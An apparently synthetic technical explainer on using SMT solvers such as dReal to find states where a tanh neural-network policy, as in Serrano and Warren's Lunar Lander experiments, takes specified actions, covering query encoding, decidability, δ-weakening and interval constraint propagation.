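# Using SMT solvers such as dReal to find inputs where a neural network policy takes specified actions

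## What does it mean to ask a policy which states lead to an action?

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state of an environment. A trained neural network policy with fixed weights is a mathematical function from states to actions, so one can ask which states produce a given action. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula true, including formulas about real numbers. Given a formula that describes the network, a region of states and an action, the solver finds a state in the region where the policy takes the action, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

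In *Introspection Learning*, Serrano and Warren (2019) pose the question in this form for policies with tanh neurons. Many solvers cannot handle the smooth tanh function. The paper uses dReal, which accepts non-linear functions but sometimes returns a state that does not satisfy the query.

### Policy networks and the Lunar Lander task

A state is a list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, and an action is one of the things the agent can do next. Serrano and Warren ran their main experiment on Lunar Lander, a simulated game in which the agent must land a spacecraft on a pad. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, which documents the version now in use, lists eight numbers in a state: the horizontal and vertical positions x and y, the velocity in each direction, the tilt angle, the angular velocity, and two flags, each 0 or 1, that show whether each leg is touching the ground. The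 pad is at x = 0, y = 0. The agent has four possible actions, which are to do nothing or to fire the left orientation engine, the main engine, or the right orientation engine.

The reward rises as the craft comes closer to the pad, slows down and levels out. Firing an engine costs a fraction of a point per frame, each leg on the ground brings 10 points, and the episode closes with 100 points for a safe landing or minus 100 for a crash. Serrano and Warren counted the task as solved once the average over 100 episodes reached 200. In the current version x and y range from −2.5 to 2.5, although an episode stops as soon as the craft drifts out of view, at a distance of 1 to either side. The formal state space therefore takes in many states from which no game ever continues. (The maintainers changed these limits in version 3 of the task, so they are not the limits of 2019.)

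A policy network is a neural network that takes a state and outputs either an action or a score for each action, in which case the policy takes the action with the highest score. The network Serrano and Warren used for Lunar Lander takes eight numbers as input. Each of the 32 neurons in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers, adds a constant called a bias, and applies tanh, an S-shaped function whose output is always between −1 and 1. A second hidden layer of 32 neurons does the same with the outputs of the first. Four output neurons, one per action, then each compute a weighted sum of those 32 values plus a bias, without applying tanh. The network has 1,476 weights and biases in total.

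The four outputs are Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is an estimate of the total reward if the agent takes that action now and acts well afterwards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Serrano and Warren trained the network with Double DQN, a standard algorithm that adjusts the estimates towards the rewards the agent collects. The policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, however small its lead. If the main engine has a Q-value of 31 and the other actions have 12, 15 and 10 (invented figures), the policy fires the main engine, and it would do the same if the main engine's Q-value were 15.1.

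### The forward and the inverse question

A forward pass runs the network once on a given state to find which action the policy would take there. For the Lunar Lander network, this requires very little computation, about 1,400 multiplications and 64 evaluations of tanh.

The inverse question is which states lead the policy to take a given action. For example, suppose the craft is to the right of the landing zone, with x above 0.25. Is there any such state in which the policy takes an action that carries the craft further right? Running the network backwards cannot answer this, because four scores do not determine eight inputs, and the question specifies only which score is highest. The answer may be a large region of states, a few small scattered regions, or no states.

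Serrano and Warren start from people's ability to consider how they would act in situations that have never come up. They ask the policy whether there are states such that "in these situations you would select actions A, B, and C". The interesting actions are the ones that look plainly wrong, such as a car's policy steering off an empty, unobstructed road. One would like to learn of such a state before the car meets it. They define an introspection oracle that does not depend on any particular solver. It takes a set of acceptable state-action pairs and returns either no answer or a state that, paired with the policy's action there, truly belongs to the set.

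Serrano and Warren concede that simulation and testing could find the same states as a solver, but they claim that generating the states analytically saves time and makes the policy more robust when the bad actions can be specified beforehand. The time saved depends on how rare the states are. Suppose the policy takes the bad action only in a region that spans a twentieth of the range of each of the six continuous variables. That region fills one part in 64 million of the space, so a million states drawn uniformly at random will miss it about 98% of the time. If the region is large, a few thousand forward passes will find it faster than any solver. States sampled from actual play cluster around those the current policy tends to visit, so they won't reveal a fault elsewhere until something pushes the craft there.

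Sampling also cannot show that no such state exists. Even if a million sampled states show no fault, the samples alone don't limit what the network does between them. A bound on how fast the scores can change from one state to the next could cover these gaps, but the proof would then depend on that bound, and it would need a very large grid of samples. With 100 values for each of the six continuous variables, the grid has 10¹² points for each setting of the two leg flags. An SMT solver checks whole regions of states at once, so it can prove that no such state exists.

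By 2019, other groups had already used SMT solvers to verify neural networks, mostly networks with simpler neurons than tanh. In *Verisig* (2018), Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues had verified a sigmoid-based controller, trained by reinforcement learning, for Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. They asked whether the car always reaches the top, which depends on how the car and the network behave together over time. Serrano and Warren instead asked about a single choice by the network on its own, and they wanted the states themselves for further training. Any claim that Serrano and Warren came first should be limited to that form of the question.

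### How an SMT solver works

A formula joins elementary statements such as x > 0.25 with "and", "or" and "not". A theory defines the symbols in those statements. For example, the theory of real arithmetic gives +, × and < their usual meanings over the real numbers. A satisfying assignment gives every variable a value so that the formula is true. If no such assignment exists, the formula is unsatisfiable and the solver returns unsat. For a policy, a satisfying assignment contains a state that leads to the specified action, and unsat means that the region being searched has no such state.

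Most SMT solvers divide the work between a SAT solver and a theory solver. The SAT solver handles the "and", "or" and "not", and treats each elementary statement as a symbol that is true or false. It decides by guessing a value for a symbol, propagates by filling in the values that its guesses force, and backtracks to try the other value when it reaches a contradiction. The theory solver then checks whether the true and false values assigned to the statements are consistent with arithmetic.

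A small example adapted from *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a general introduction to the field, shows how the SAT solver and the theory solver interact. Let p stand for "x ≥ 0.25" and q for "x ≥ 0.5", and take the formula "not p, and (p or q)". The SAT solver works on this formula without using the meanings of p and q. It sets p to false, which forces q to be true. The theory solver rejects this assignment because no number is both below 0.25 and at least 0.5. It returns the reason as a new clause, "p or not q", which holds for every real number and is called a theory lemma. With the lemma added, q must be both true and false. The SAT solver has no guesses to revise, so it reports unsat. The process always ends because a finite set of elementary statements can produce only finitely many lemmas.

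*Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli, 2006) describes the general design, called DPLL(T). DPLL is the decide, propagate and backtrack procedure, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, and T is the chosen theory. The SAT solver handles every "or", so the theory solver only has to check lists of statements that must all hold. In practice, the theory solver checks partial combinations while the SAT solver is still building them, and it tries to return short lemmas, because a lemma that forbids only one complete combination may contain thousands of statements and rule out almost nothing else.

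How much work the SAT solver does depends on the network. For a tanh policy it does little, because the network is a list of equations that must all hold. An "or" appears only if the query contains one, such as x below −0.25 or above 0.25. Nearly all the difficulty is in the arithmetic, so it depends on the activation function, which is the function each neuron applies to its weighted sum.

### Why the activation function matters

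The most common activation in verification work is ReLU, which returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph consists of two straight lines. Once we fix which line applies to each neuron, the whole network is a linear function and the query becomes a list of linear inequalities. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) note in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, the paper behind dReal's method, that efficient algorithms exist for SMT problems in linear arithmetic. The remaining difficulty is the number of cases. A ReLU network the size of the Lunar Lander policy has 64 neurons and so up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, around 18 billion billion, though most are impossible in any small region. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case, but there is an algorithm that always finishes with a correct answer.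 Ivanov and colleagues reported in 2018 that tools for ReLU networks could handle several layers of a few hundred neurons each.

Tanh and its close relative the sigmoid have no straight pieces. Both are built from the exponential function:

tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)  and  σ(x) = eˣ / (eˣ + 1).

A query about a tanh network is therefore a formula of real arithmetic with exponentials. Logicians study whether any algorithm can settle all such formulas. They call a theory decidable if some algorithm correctly answers every question in it after finitely many steps.

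Alfred Tarski proved that real arithmetic is decidable when formulas use only addition and multiplication, and so contain only polynomials. Gao and colleagues describe the complexity of the known algorithms as very high. Adding the sine function makes the theory undecidable. Sine crosses zero at infinitely many evenly spaced points, so a formula can use those points to represent the whole numbers, and no algorithm can answer every question about equations in whole numbers.

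The exponential function has no such repeating zeros, and nobody knows whether real arithmetic that includes it is decidable. Tarski raised the problem, which has been open since the 1950s. Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, says roughly that numbers and their exponentials satisfy no algebraic equations beyond those forced by the basic laws of exponentials. If it is true, real arithmetic with exponentials is decidable, and Ivanov and colleagues concluded that queries about sigmoid networks would then be decidable too. They add that similar results hold for tanh.

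Ivanov and colleagues also proved, without the conjecture, that queries about sigmoid networks with one hidden layer are decidable. Their assumptions, which they call mild, are that e raised to each first-layer bias is rational and that the ends of the input intervals meet a similar condition. A bias stored in a computer is rational, and e raised to a non-zero rational power is irrational, so a real network meets the condition only after a tiny adjustment. The result also doesn't cover the Lunar Lander policy, which has two hidden layers.

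Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, asked whether the dependence also runs the other way: would a method that settles every network query settle Tarski's problem? They proved that it would, for networks that may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common activation called NLReLU, which for positive x equals ln(1 + x). The core of the proof is an identity for x between 0 and 1:

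σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x).

The inverse sigmoid is ln(x) − ln(1 − x), and twice the inverse tanh is ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x). Subtracting the second from the first and adding ln(1 + x), which NLReLU supplies, leaves ln(x). Logarithms turn products into sums, so the proof can rebuild multiplication from network parts, and then enough of the exponential function to express Tarski's problem. Isac and colleagues leave removing NLReLU to future work. For networks with tanh alone, the queries are decidable if exponential arithmetic is, but they could turn out to be decidable even if it is not.

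Serrano and Warren credit dReal with overcoming the undecidability of real arithmetic with non-linear functions. That is fair for their query language, because it includes sine. But a query about a tanh network over a simple range of states doesn't need sine, and nobody has proved whether such queries are decidable.

For most queries the open problem has little practical effect. In a closed, bounded region, the specified action's score has some largest lead over the best of the other scores. If this lead is positive, a long enough search will find a state that qualifies. If it is negative, increasingly fine bounds on the network's output will eventually prove that no state does. Only when the lead is exactly zero can both methods run forever, because no finite precision separates a tie from a very small difference. dReal avoids this case by allowing every constraint to be off by a small tolerance,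 which is also why some of the states it returns do not qualify.

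## How is the question written as a formula?

A query is a list of statements that must all hold at once. Some give every variable a finite range, and others narrow the state to the region of interest. The rest describe the network and set the action constraint, which restricts the policy to a particular action or range of actions.

### A network with two actions

A policy network with a single input is enough to show every part of the encoding. The state is one number x between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons compute tanh(x + 1) and tanh(x − 1). The unwanted action A has the score tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1). Action B has a constant score c, which an output neuron produces when its weights are zero and its bias is c. The policy takes A where

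tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) ≥ c.

The left side is symmetric about x = 0, where it peaks at about 1.523, and it falls to 0.964 at both ends of the range. With c = 1.5, the inequality holds for |x| up to about 0.19, and a solver may return any state in that interval. No state satisfies the inequality with c = 1.6, and every state does with c = 0.9.

In Python, with the syntax from the README of dReal, the query for c = 1.5 is:

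```python
from dreal import *

x = Variable("x")
c = 1.5

query = And(-1 <= x, x <= 1,
            tanh(x + 1) - tanh(x - 1) >= c)

print(CheckSatisfiability(query, 0.001))
```

The number 0.001 is δ (delta), the amount by which dReal may relax each constraint. The function returns an interval for each variable, or nothing if the formula is unsatisfiable. In the README's example, x, y and z lie between 0 and 10 and must satisfy sin(x) + cos(y) = z. dReal returns three intervals, each less than 0.001 wide.

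Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models via Certificate*, introduce SMT solving with a toy tanh network of about the same size. They ask whether

g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 3/2

is negative for any x ≥ 0. The answer is unsat, because the lowest value of g in that region is about 0.18, at x = 0. But g is slightly negative at x = −0.2, so a region that began there would have contained a solution. A small change in the region can reverse the answer for the same network.

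### Nested expressions and named variables

The program above writes A's score as one nested expression in x. Each extra layer in a network adds another level of nesting. In the *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix*, for example, a function learned for an inverted pendulum has the form V = tanh(W₂ tanh(W₁x + B₁) + B₂). Here x holds the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, W₁ and W₂ are the weights, and B₁ and B₂ are the biases.

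The alternative is to give each hidden neuron its own variable and its own equation:

```python
h1 = Variable("h1")
h2 = Variable("h2")

query = And(-1 <= x, x <= 1,
            -1 <= h1, h1 <= 1,
            -1 <= h2, h2 <= 1,
            h1 == tanh(x + 1),
            h2 == tanh(x - 1),
            h1 - h2 >= c)
```

Edwards and colleagues give the general form of these equations. If z₀ is the state and the network has k hidden layers, then

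zᵢ = σᵢ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, k, and zₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁ zₖ + bₖ₊₁,

where σᵢ is the activation function of layer i and zₖ₊₁ holds the scores.

Before any relaxation by δ, the nested and named versions have the same solutions for x, because each value of x determines h1 and h2. However, the nested version is larger. In the Lunar Lander network, which has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, one score written out in full contains 32 + 32 × 32 = 1,056 copies of tanh, and a third hidden layer of the same width would raise that to almost 34,000. For the existing two layers, the named version needs 64 tanh equations however many scores the query compares, but it adds 64 variables.

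Some encodings use even more variables. *MUC-G4* (2025) gives each hidden neuron one variable for its weighted sum and another for its output, which would make 128 for this network. *Incorrect by Construction* (2020) uses intermediate variables in the same way for piecewise-linear networks, where each activation also adds an "or" to the formula. In dReal, intermediate variables also change the effect of δ, because they add an equation to relax at every neuron.

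Every version of the formula needs the trained weights at full precision. Rounding them to three decimals gives a slightly different policy, so the states and proofs the solver returns apply to that policy and not necessarily to the trained one.

### Bounds, regions and units

Gao and colleagues define their problem only for formulas in which every variable ranges over a bounded interval. Their proof that an algorithm can always answer depends on these bounds. Over a bounded region, one can compute a finite grid so fine that every function in the formula changes by less than δ/4 between neighbouring points, then check each point. An unbounded region would need an infinite grid. dReal does not use this grid in practice, but its guarantee has the same condition. The toy question of Edwards and colleagues has x ≥ 0 but no upper limit, so it would need one before the guarantee applied.

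The bounds for hidden neurons follow directly from tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. A variable for a weighted sum in the second layer can't exceed the sum of the absolute values of its bias and weights. Simple bounds like these add almost no work for the solver. According to dReal's reference pages, dReal applies them directly to its starting box, the product of one interval per variable.

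Whoever writes the query also has to choose bounds for the state. In Lunar Lander, keeping x between −1 and 1 stops the solver from returning a state where the craft is out of view. The two leg-contact flags are either 0 or 1, but if the query treats them as real variables between 0 and 1, the solver may return a state where the left leg's flag is 0.4. dReal's *Variable Class Reference* lists integer and binary variables alongside continuous ones, so the query can declare the flags as binary. Another option is to fix the flags and run a separate query for each of their four settings.

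The region of interest may have almost any shape, because the definition of Gao and colleagues allows every combination of "and", "or" and "not" over comparisons between computable functions. "Faster than 0.5" is vₓ² + v_y² > 0.25. A region in two pieces needs an "or". A short dReal script from MIT, which tests an inequality everywhere except close to zero, has this form:

```python
Or(And(-1e6 <= x, x <= -1e-6), And(1e-6 <= x, x <= 1e6))
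```

The limits of a million approximate "all x" while keeping the domain bounded. The script then adds the negation of the inequality its author wants to prove. If the solver reports that no solution exists, the inequality holds throughout that domain.

It is easy to write the formula's bounds in the wrong units. Many training programs normalise the inputs, for instance by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, so the network never receives the original numbers. Suppose the horizontal position had a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4 (invented figures). The region x > 0.25 becomes x′ > 0.375 in the network's units. Someone who left the bound at 0.25 would unknowingly be asking about x > 0.2. The documentation for CAISAR, a verification tool hosted by Frama-C, gives the example of ACAS Xu, a family of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. The ACAS Xu developers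 normalised the inputs during training, so the bounds in the property need the same conversion. Alternatively, the formula can include the normalisation as one more layer, which keeps the region in physical units.

### The action constraint

With several discrete actions, the policy takes action a when its score is at least as high as every other score:

s_a ≥ s_j for every action j other than a.

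For Lunar Lander, this gives three inequalities joined by "and". Each score is a weighted sum of the same 32 second-layer neurons, so comparing two scores reduces to one weighted sum of those neurons, with the differences between the two sets of weights as coefficients.

Many verification tools instead expect the property the user hopes is true, and negate it to search for a counterexample. To prove that the policy never takes A, the property is that in every state of the region, some other action scores higher than A. Its negation is the list of inequalities above. The property requires only one other action to score higher than A, so with more than two actions it is not the same as "A has the lowest score".

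With ≥, the formula counts a tie as the policy taking A. Software that picks the highest-scoring action breaks ties by a fixed rule, often by taking the first action in the list, so the policy may take B in an exact tie. Writing > excludes ties from the formula but makes little difference in dReal. Gao and colleagues turn g ≥ 0 into the equation g − v = 0, where v is a new variable whose range starts at 0. For g > 0, they use the same equation but exclude 0 from the range of v. Once dReal relaxes the equation by δ, both versions accept inputs where A scores slightly below B.

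A query can require A's score to exceed the others by a margin m. In the small network with c = 1.5, a margin of 0.01 shrinks the interval of qualifying inputs from 0.19 to about 0.14 on either side of zero. With a margin of 0.03, no input qualifies, although the policy does take A near x = 0. An unsat answer to a query with a margin therefore shows only that A's score never exceeds the others by that margin.

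When several actions are equally bad, the constraint is an "or": the first has the highest score, or the second does, and so on. The bad actions don't need to be compared with each other, because one of them only has to match or beat every action outside the group. Drake, the robotics toolkit whose symbolic library dReal incorporates, also provides max, so the constraint for two bad actions out of four can be written as max(s₁, s₂) ≥ max(s₃, s₄). Running a separate query for each bad action instead finds an example of each, if there is one.

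Policies that end in a softmax need a decision about what "takes" means. A softmax turns scores into probabilities:

p_a = exp(s_a) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n)).

The action with the highest score also has the highest probability, so if the policy always takes the most probable action, the query can compare the raw scores and leave out the softmax. If the policy instead samples its action from the probabilities, every action is possible in every state, and the answer to "can it take A?" is always yes. The query should then require A's probability, p_A, to be at least some threshold p. With two actions, this is the same as requiring A's score to exceed the other score by at least ln(p / (1 − p)), which is about 2.2 for a probability of 0.9. With four actions, the exact condition involves a sum of exponentials. For the same probability, a lead of 2.2 over each other action is necessary and a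 lead of 3.3 over each is sufficient, so the query can replace the exact condition with a looser or stricter one that only compares scores.

The two readings can describe very different behaviour. If the small network picks the action with the higher score, it takes A only in states within 0.19 of zero. If it samples from a softmax over the same two scores, the probability of A is between 37% and 51% in every state.

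When actions are continuous, the formula bounds the network's output instead of comparing scores. The controllers that Ivanov and colleagues study have sigmoid or tanh hidden layers and a linear last layer that outputs the control signals, so a query might require a steering angle of at least 0.3. A range makes more sense than an exact value, because the states that produce exactly 0.3 form a thin surface with little practical meaning. For several outputs, *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes the possible actions with a polytope, a region defined by linear inequalities. If the software clips the output before using it, the formula has to account for this by defining "full throttle", for example, as a raw output at or above the limit.

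### The introspection oracle

Serrano and Warren state their algorithm without mentioning any of these encodings. Let S be the set of states, A the set of actions and π the policy. They write 𝒫ᵣ(S × A) for the sets of state-action pairs that one can define with real arithmetic and common non-linear functions such as sin, log, max and tanh. An introspection oracle for π is a map

ω_π : 𝒫ᵣ(S × A) → {⊥} + S

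such that, if ω_π(U) is not ⊥, the pair (ω_π(U), π(ω_π(U))) belongs to U. The input U is the query. The output is either a state or the symbol ⊥, which stands for "no answer". Because U contains pairs, it can tie the action to the state, as in "steer left if the obstacle is on the left".

The definition requires only that any returned state be genuine. An oracle that always returned ⊥ would satisfy it, so Serrano and Warren call an oracle non-trivial if it returns a state for at least one query. This is still a very weak requirement, since a program that checks the same fixed state every time, and returns it when it qualifies, would meet it. To get an oracle that is useful in practice, they rely on dReal and on *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012), in which Gao, Avigad and Clarke prove that numerical methods can always reach one of two approximate answers when all the quantifiers are bounded.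 The theorem does not limit how long that takes in a particular case, so only experiments can show whether a solver finds usable states for a given policy in a few seconds.

In this scheme, ⊥ means that the solver proved no matching state exists, ran out of time, or returned a state that failed a forward pass. These outcomes can be grouped together when collecting training examples because none of them supplies a usable state. Serrano and Warren use the solver's separate answers when judging a policy, where the distinction matters a great deal.

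### The Lunar Lander queries

For Lunar Lander, Serrano and Warren looked for states outside the landing zone, with x < −0.25 or x > 0.25, in which the policy prefers an action that moves the craft further from it. Let "right" be an action that pushes the craft to the right and "left" one that pushes it to the left. The query is then

(x > 0.25 and Q_right ≥ Q_j for every action j) or (x < −0.25 and Q_left ≥ Q_j for every action j).

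The region and the action constraint use only polynomial inequalities, so all the tanh terms in the formula come from the network. Serrano and Warren adopted this restriction for all their experiments.

Serrano and Warren describe the bad action by its effect, but which of the four actions has that effect can depend on the craft's tilt. The main engine pushes along the craft's own axis, so it drives the craft to the right when the craft tilts right and to the left when it tilts left. Velocity also matters, because a craft at x = 0.3 that is moving quickly towards the pad may need to brake by firing an engine that pushes it away. A query that fixes only the position and the engine would return this sensible manoeuvre along with the real mistakes. Adding the condition vₓ ≥ 0 when the craft is to the right of the pad would exclude it, but could also exclude mistakes that the policy makes while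 drifting slowly inwards.

They also divided the region into boxes and ran the solver on each one. A solver call returns at most one example, which may not be typical, so using separate boxes spreads the examples across the region. Serrano and Warren recommend dividing the region finely enough to give many diverse examples, and they skipped the parts of the state space where they considered a qualifying state impossible. They did this by hand, call the result ad hoc, and suggest that future versions should learn the regions.

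Cutting each of the six continuous variables into ten pieces gives a million boxes for every setting of the leg flags. Serrano and Warren allowed five seconds per query during training, and at that limit a million timeouts would take 58 days. But smaller boxes are usually easier for a solver. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that many small regions may take no longer than a few large ones, until there are so many dimensions that the number of regions becomes unmanageable.

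Their example is a version of Mountain Car with only two state variables and three actions. They kept dividing any cell that they estimated the car might not leave in one step, and ended with 341,523 cells. Testing each action in each cell takes just over a million queries. The complete search found 344,127 pairs of a cell and a possible action, so fewer than 1% of the cells allow more than one action. Using small cells only along the boundaries between actions could therefore avoid many of these queries, though their cells also had to be small to follow the car's movement.

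Serrano and Warren call the design of the queries "one of the main engineering challenges" of their method, and their results support this. For policies trained in the ordinary way, the solver proved that no bad state existed in about 6% of cases with one selection of regions and in 83% with another, so both figures depend on the regions chosen. What counts as bad is equally open to choice. They mention the opposite query, which would look for states where the policy moves the craft the right way and could then earn extra reward. They preferred to target the obviously risky actions and leave the agent free to explore the rest.

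A query can only use quantities that the formula contains. In Lunar Lander, "to the right of the pad" is a single inequality because the horizontal position is one of the inputs. The query for the car that steers off an empty road is harder to write. If the car's policy takes camera images, the state is a list of pixel values, and someone would have to express "an empty road" as a condition on those values before a solver could start.

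## How does dReal search for an answer?

dReal starts with the box of all values the query allows. It discards parts of the box where the constraints cannot hold, splits what remains, and repeats. If nothing is left, it returns unsat. If it reaches a box so small that further splitting would make no difference at the chosen tolerance, it returns that box with the answer δ-sat, which refers to a slightly relaxed version of the query.

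### The δ-weakening

The relaxed version is called the δ-weakening. Gao and colleagues rewrite every comparison as an equation f = 0 and then replace each equation with |f| ≤ δ, leaving the ranges of the variables unchanged. An inequality f ≥ 0 becomes f ≥ −δ, and *δ-Decidability over the Reals* defines the weakening directly in that form. In the two-action network with c = 1.5, the policy takes A where A's score is at least 1.5. With δ = 0.001, any score of at least 1.499 satisfies the weakened query, which widens the set of accepted inputs from about |x| ≤ 0.191 to |x| ≤ 0.195.

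The δ-decision problem asks for one of two answers:

- unsat: no values satisfy the original formula;
- δ-sat: some values satisfy its δ-weakening.

At least one answer is always correct, because every solution of the original formula also solves the weakened one. Both are correct when only the weakened formula has a solution. For example, A's score peaks at 1.5232, so with c = 1.5235 no state satisfies the query. The weakened query requires a score of only 1.5225, which every x within about 0.033 of zero reaches. The solver may then return either answer, so two versions of a solver can disagree about this query without either having a bug. A δ-sat answer here would include a false positive, a state where the policy takes B.

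A formula is δ-robust if weakening it by δ does not change whether it is true. True formulas are always robust. With c = 1.6 the query is false, but A's best score falls short by 0.077, so the query is robust at a tolerance of 0.001. With c = 1.5235 the shortfall is only 0.0003, so the query is robust only if the user lowers δ below that. For robust formulas, a correct answer to the δ-decision problem also settles the exact question. There is no general way to check robustness first, because such a check would make every exact question decidable. A formula that failed the check would have to be false, and the solver's answer would be exact for one that passed. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* concludes that robustness is undecidable for any class of formulas whose truth is undecidable.

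### Why a tolerance makes the problem decidable

An artificial example, adapted from a proof in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, shows how much a small tolerance helps. Any computer program can be used to define a number a between 0 and 1, whose i-th binary digit is 1 if the program has halted by step i and 0 otherwise. Then a = 0 exactly when the program runs forever. We can compute a to any desired precision by running the program for long enough, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether a = 0, because that is the halting problem.

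With δ = 0.001, running the program for ten steps is enough to answer the question. If it halts within those steps, a is positive, so unsat is correct. If it doesn't, the remaining digits add at most 2⁻¹⁰, about 0.00098, so |a| ≤ 0.001 and δ-sat is correct.

The bounds on the variables matter too. The equation ax = 1 has a solution unless a = 0, but the solution may be enormous. If x can be any real number, relaxing the equation by δ does not help, because when a = 0 the left side is 0 for every x, which is still far from 1. A solver would have to determine whether a is exactly 0, which again requires solving the halting problem. The values of a that cause this are contrived. The paper leaves open whether the exact problem is undecidable for bounded formulas with only addition, multiplication and sine.

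The general proof covers functions whose values a program can approximate to any precision. All such functions are continuous, so a bounded region has a finite grid on which they change by less than δ/4 between neighbouring points. The procedure evaluates each function at each grid point with an error below δ/8, and a point passes an equation if the absolute value of the result is below δ/2.

If some grid point passes every equation it needs to, the true values there are below 5δ/8, so the δ-weakening has a solution and δ-sat is correct. If every grid point fails, then at each one some necessary equation is off by at least 3δ/8. Any other point is close enough to a grid point that the same equation is still off by more than δ/8, so the original formula has no solution and unsat is correct.

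In the two-action network, A's score changes by less than 0.93 per unit of x, so a spacing of 0.00025 is fine enough for δ = 0.001. That takes 8,001 points between −1 and 1. With six inputs and the same spacing, the grid would have about 2.6 × 10²³ points, so this method is impractical for a real policy and serves only to prove that a correct procedure exists.

Gao and colleagues also show that the δ-decision problem is NP-complete for formulas built from functions such as +, ×, exp and sin. The problem is in NP because a single grid point is enough evidence for δ-sat, and a computer can check one point quickly. It is at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability because a real variable that must equal 0 or 1 can represent a Boolean variable, and a δ below 0.5 keeps the two values distinct. Tanh is built from exp, so the problem is also NP-complete for tanh networks, as the exact problem is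 for ReLU networks.

The theorem assumes a limit on how deeply functions are nested, because evaluating a long chain of functions can itself take exponential time. Gao and colleagues meet this condition by counting each nested expression as one function from a fixed list. Any given network then meets the condition trivially, but the theorem does not describe how running time grows with the number of layers.

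### Interval constraint propagation

dReal replaces the grid with interval constraint propagation, which can discard a large region with a single calculation. Gao and colleagues give the algorithm in a form equivalent to this:

```
put the starting box on a stack
while the stack is not empty:
    take the top box
    prune it with each constraint until it stops changing
    if any of the box is left:
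        if every side is shorter than ε:
            return δ-sat and the box
        split a long side and put both parts on the stack
return unsat
```

Here ε is the box size at which the search stops splitting, and it must be small enough for the user's δ. Each split must give both parts at least a fixed fraction of the side being split, as halving does, so that the boxes keep shrinking and the search ends.

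To prune a box, the solver uses interval arithmetic to bound the values a function can take inside it. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and the difference is [a − d, b − c]. For a product, the solver multiplies the endpoints in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. Tanh is an increasing function, so it maps [a, b] to [tanh(a), tanh(b)]. The solver has to round lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up so that rounding errors never exclude a value the function can take. If the resulting interval for f excludes 0, the equation f = 0 has no solution in the box, and the solver can discard it. For the constraint f ≥ 0, it can discard the box when the whole interval is negative.

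The algorithm takes the most recently added box from the stack, so it searches one part of the region in depth before returning to the rest. It can return δ-sat early, as soon as it reaches a small enough box that it cannot rule out, but it must rule out every box before it returns unsat.

### The search on the two-action network

Let f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 1.5, the amount by which A's score exceeds B's when c = 1.5. On the starting box [−1, 1], interval arithmetic places f in about [−1.5, 0.428], which settles nothing, so the solver splits the box at 0. The two halves mirror each other. On [0, 1], f lies in about [−0.738, 0.226], and the solver splits again. The next boxes on this side are:

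| Box for x | tanh(x + 1) | tanh(x − 1) | f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 1] | [0.905, 0.964] | [−0.462, 0] | [−0.595, −0.074] | discard |
| [0, 0.5] | [0.762, 0.905] | [−0.762, −0.462] | [−0.276, 0.167] | split |
| [0.25, 0.5] | [0.848, 0.905] | [−0.635, −0.462] | [−0.190, 0.040] | split |
| [0, 0.25] | [0.762, 0.848] | [−0.762, −0.635] | [−0.103, 0.110] | split |

One calculation removes all of [0.5, 1], where the grid needed 2,000 points.

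The bounds on [0, 0.5] are much looser than necessary. They allow A's score to reach 1.667, although its true maximum is 1.523, because x occurs twice in the expression. The first term is largest at x = 0.5, and the second contributes most at x = 0. Interval arithmetic adds the two extremes as if x could take both values at once. Similarly, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic places it in [−1, 1] when x is between 0 and 1.

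Loose bounds make the solver split more often. The box [0.25, 0.5] holds no solution, because A's score is 1.483 at x = 0.25 and falls as x increases. But the upper bound on the score is 1.540, so the solver can't discard the box. It halves the box and discards [0.375, 0.5], but the bound on [0.25, 0.375] is 1.515, so it must split once more.

Halving [0, 0.5] four more times, keeping the lower half each time, gives the box [0, 0.03125], where f is between about 0.010 and 0.036. By these bounds, the policy takes A for every x in the box, so a solver that checks for this can stop and return a genuine solution.

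Pruning can also shrink a box without splitting it. Gao and colleagues give the example x − y² = 0 with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. If y were between 2 and 4, y² would be at least 4, but x is at most 2, so one step cuts the range of y to [0, 2].

The same reasoning works backwards through the network. On [−1, 1], tanh(x + 1) is at most 0.964. For A's score to reach 1.5, −tanh(x − 1) must be at least 0.536, which requires x ≤ 0.401. By symmetry, x ≥ −0.401. On this shorter interval, tanh(x + 1) is at most 0.886, and repeating the argument gives |x| ≤ 0.284, then 0.238. These limits approach the true boundary at 0.191 before the solver has split any interval.

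Gao and colleagues single out a pruning method called box consistency. It tests each value of one variable while leaving the others as intervals, and keeps the value only if the constraint could still hold. The variable's new range is the shortest interval that contains all the values kept. If x is the only variable, it has the same value everywhere it appears, so the double counting disappears and the method could cut [−1, 1] to about [−0.191, 0.191] in one application. In Lunar Lander, the other inputs would still range over intervals, so most of the overestimate would remain.

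### Which pruning methods are safe

A solver can use any pruning method that meets three conditions, which Gao and colleagues label W1 to W3:

- W1: pruning never enlarges the box.
- W2: if any of the box is left, the interval for f on that part contains 0.
- W3: pruning never removes a solution.

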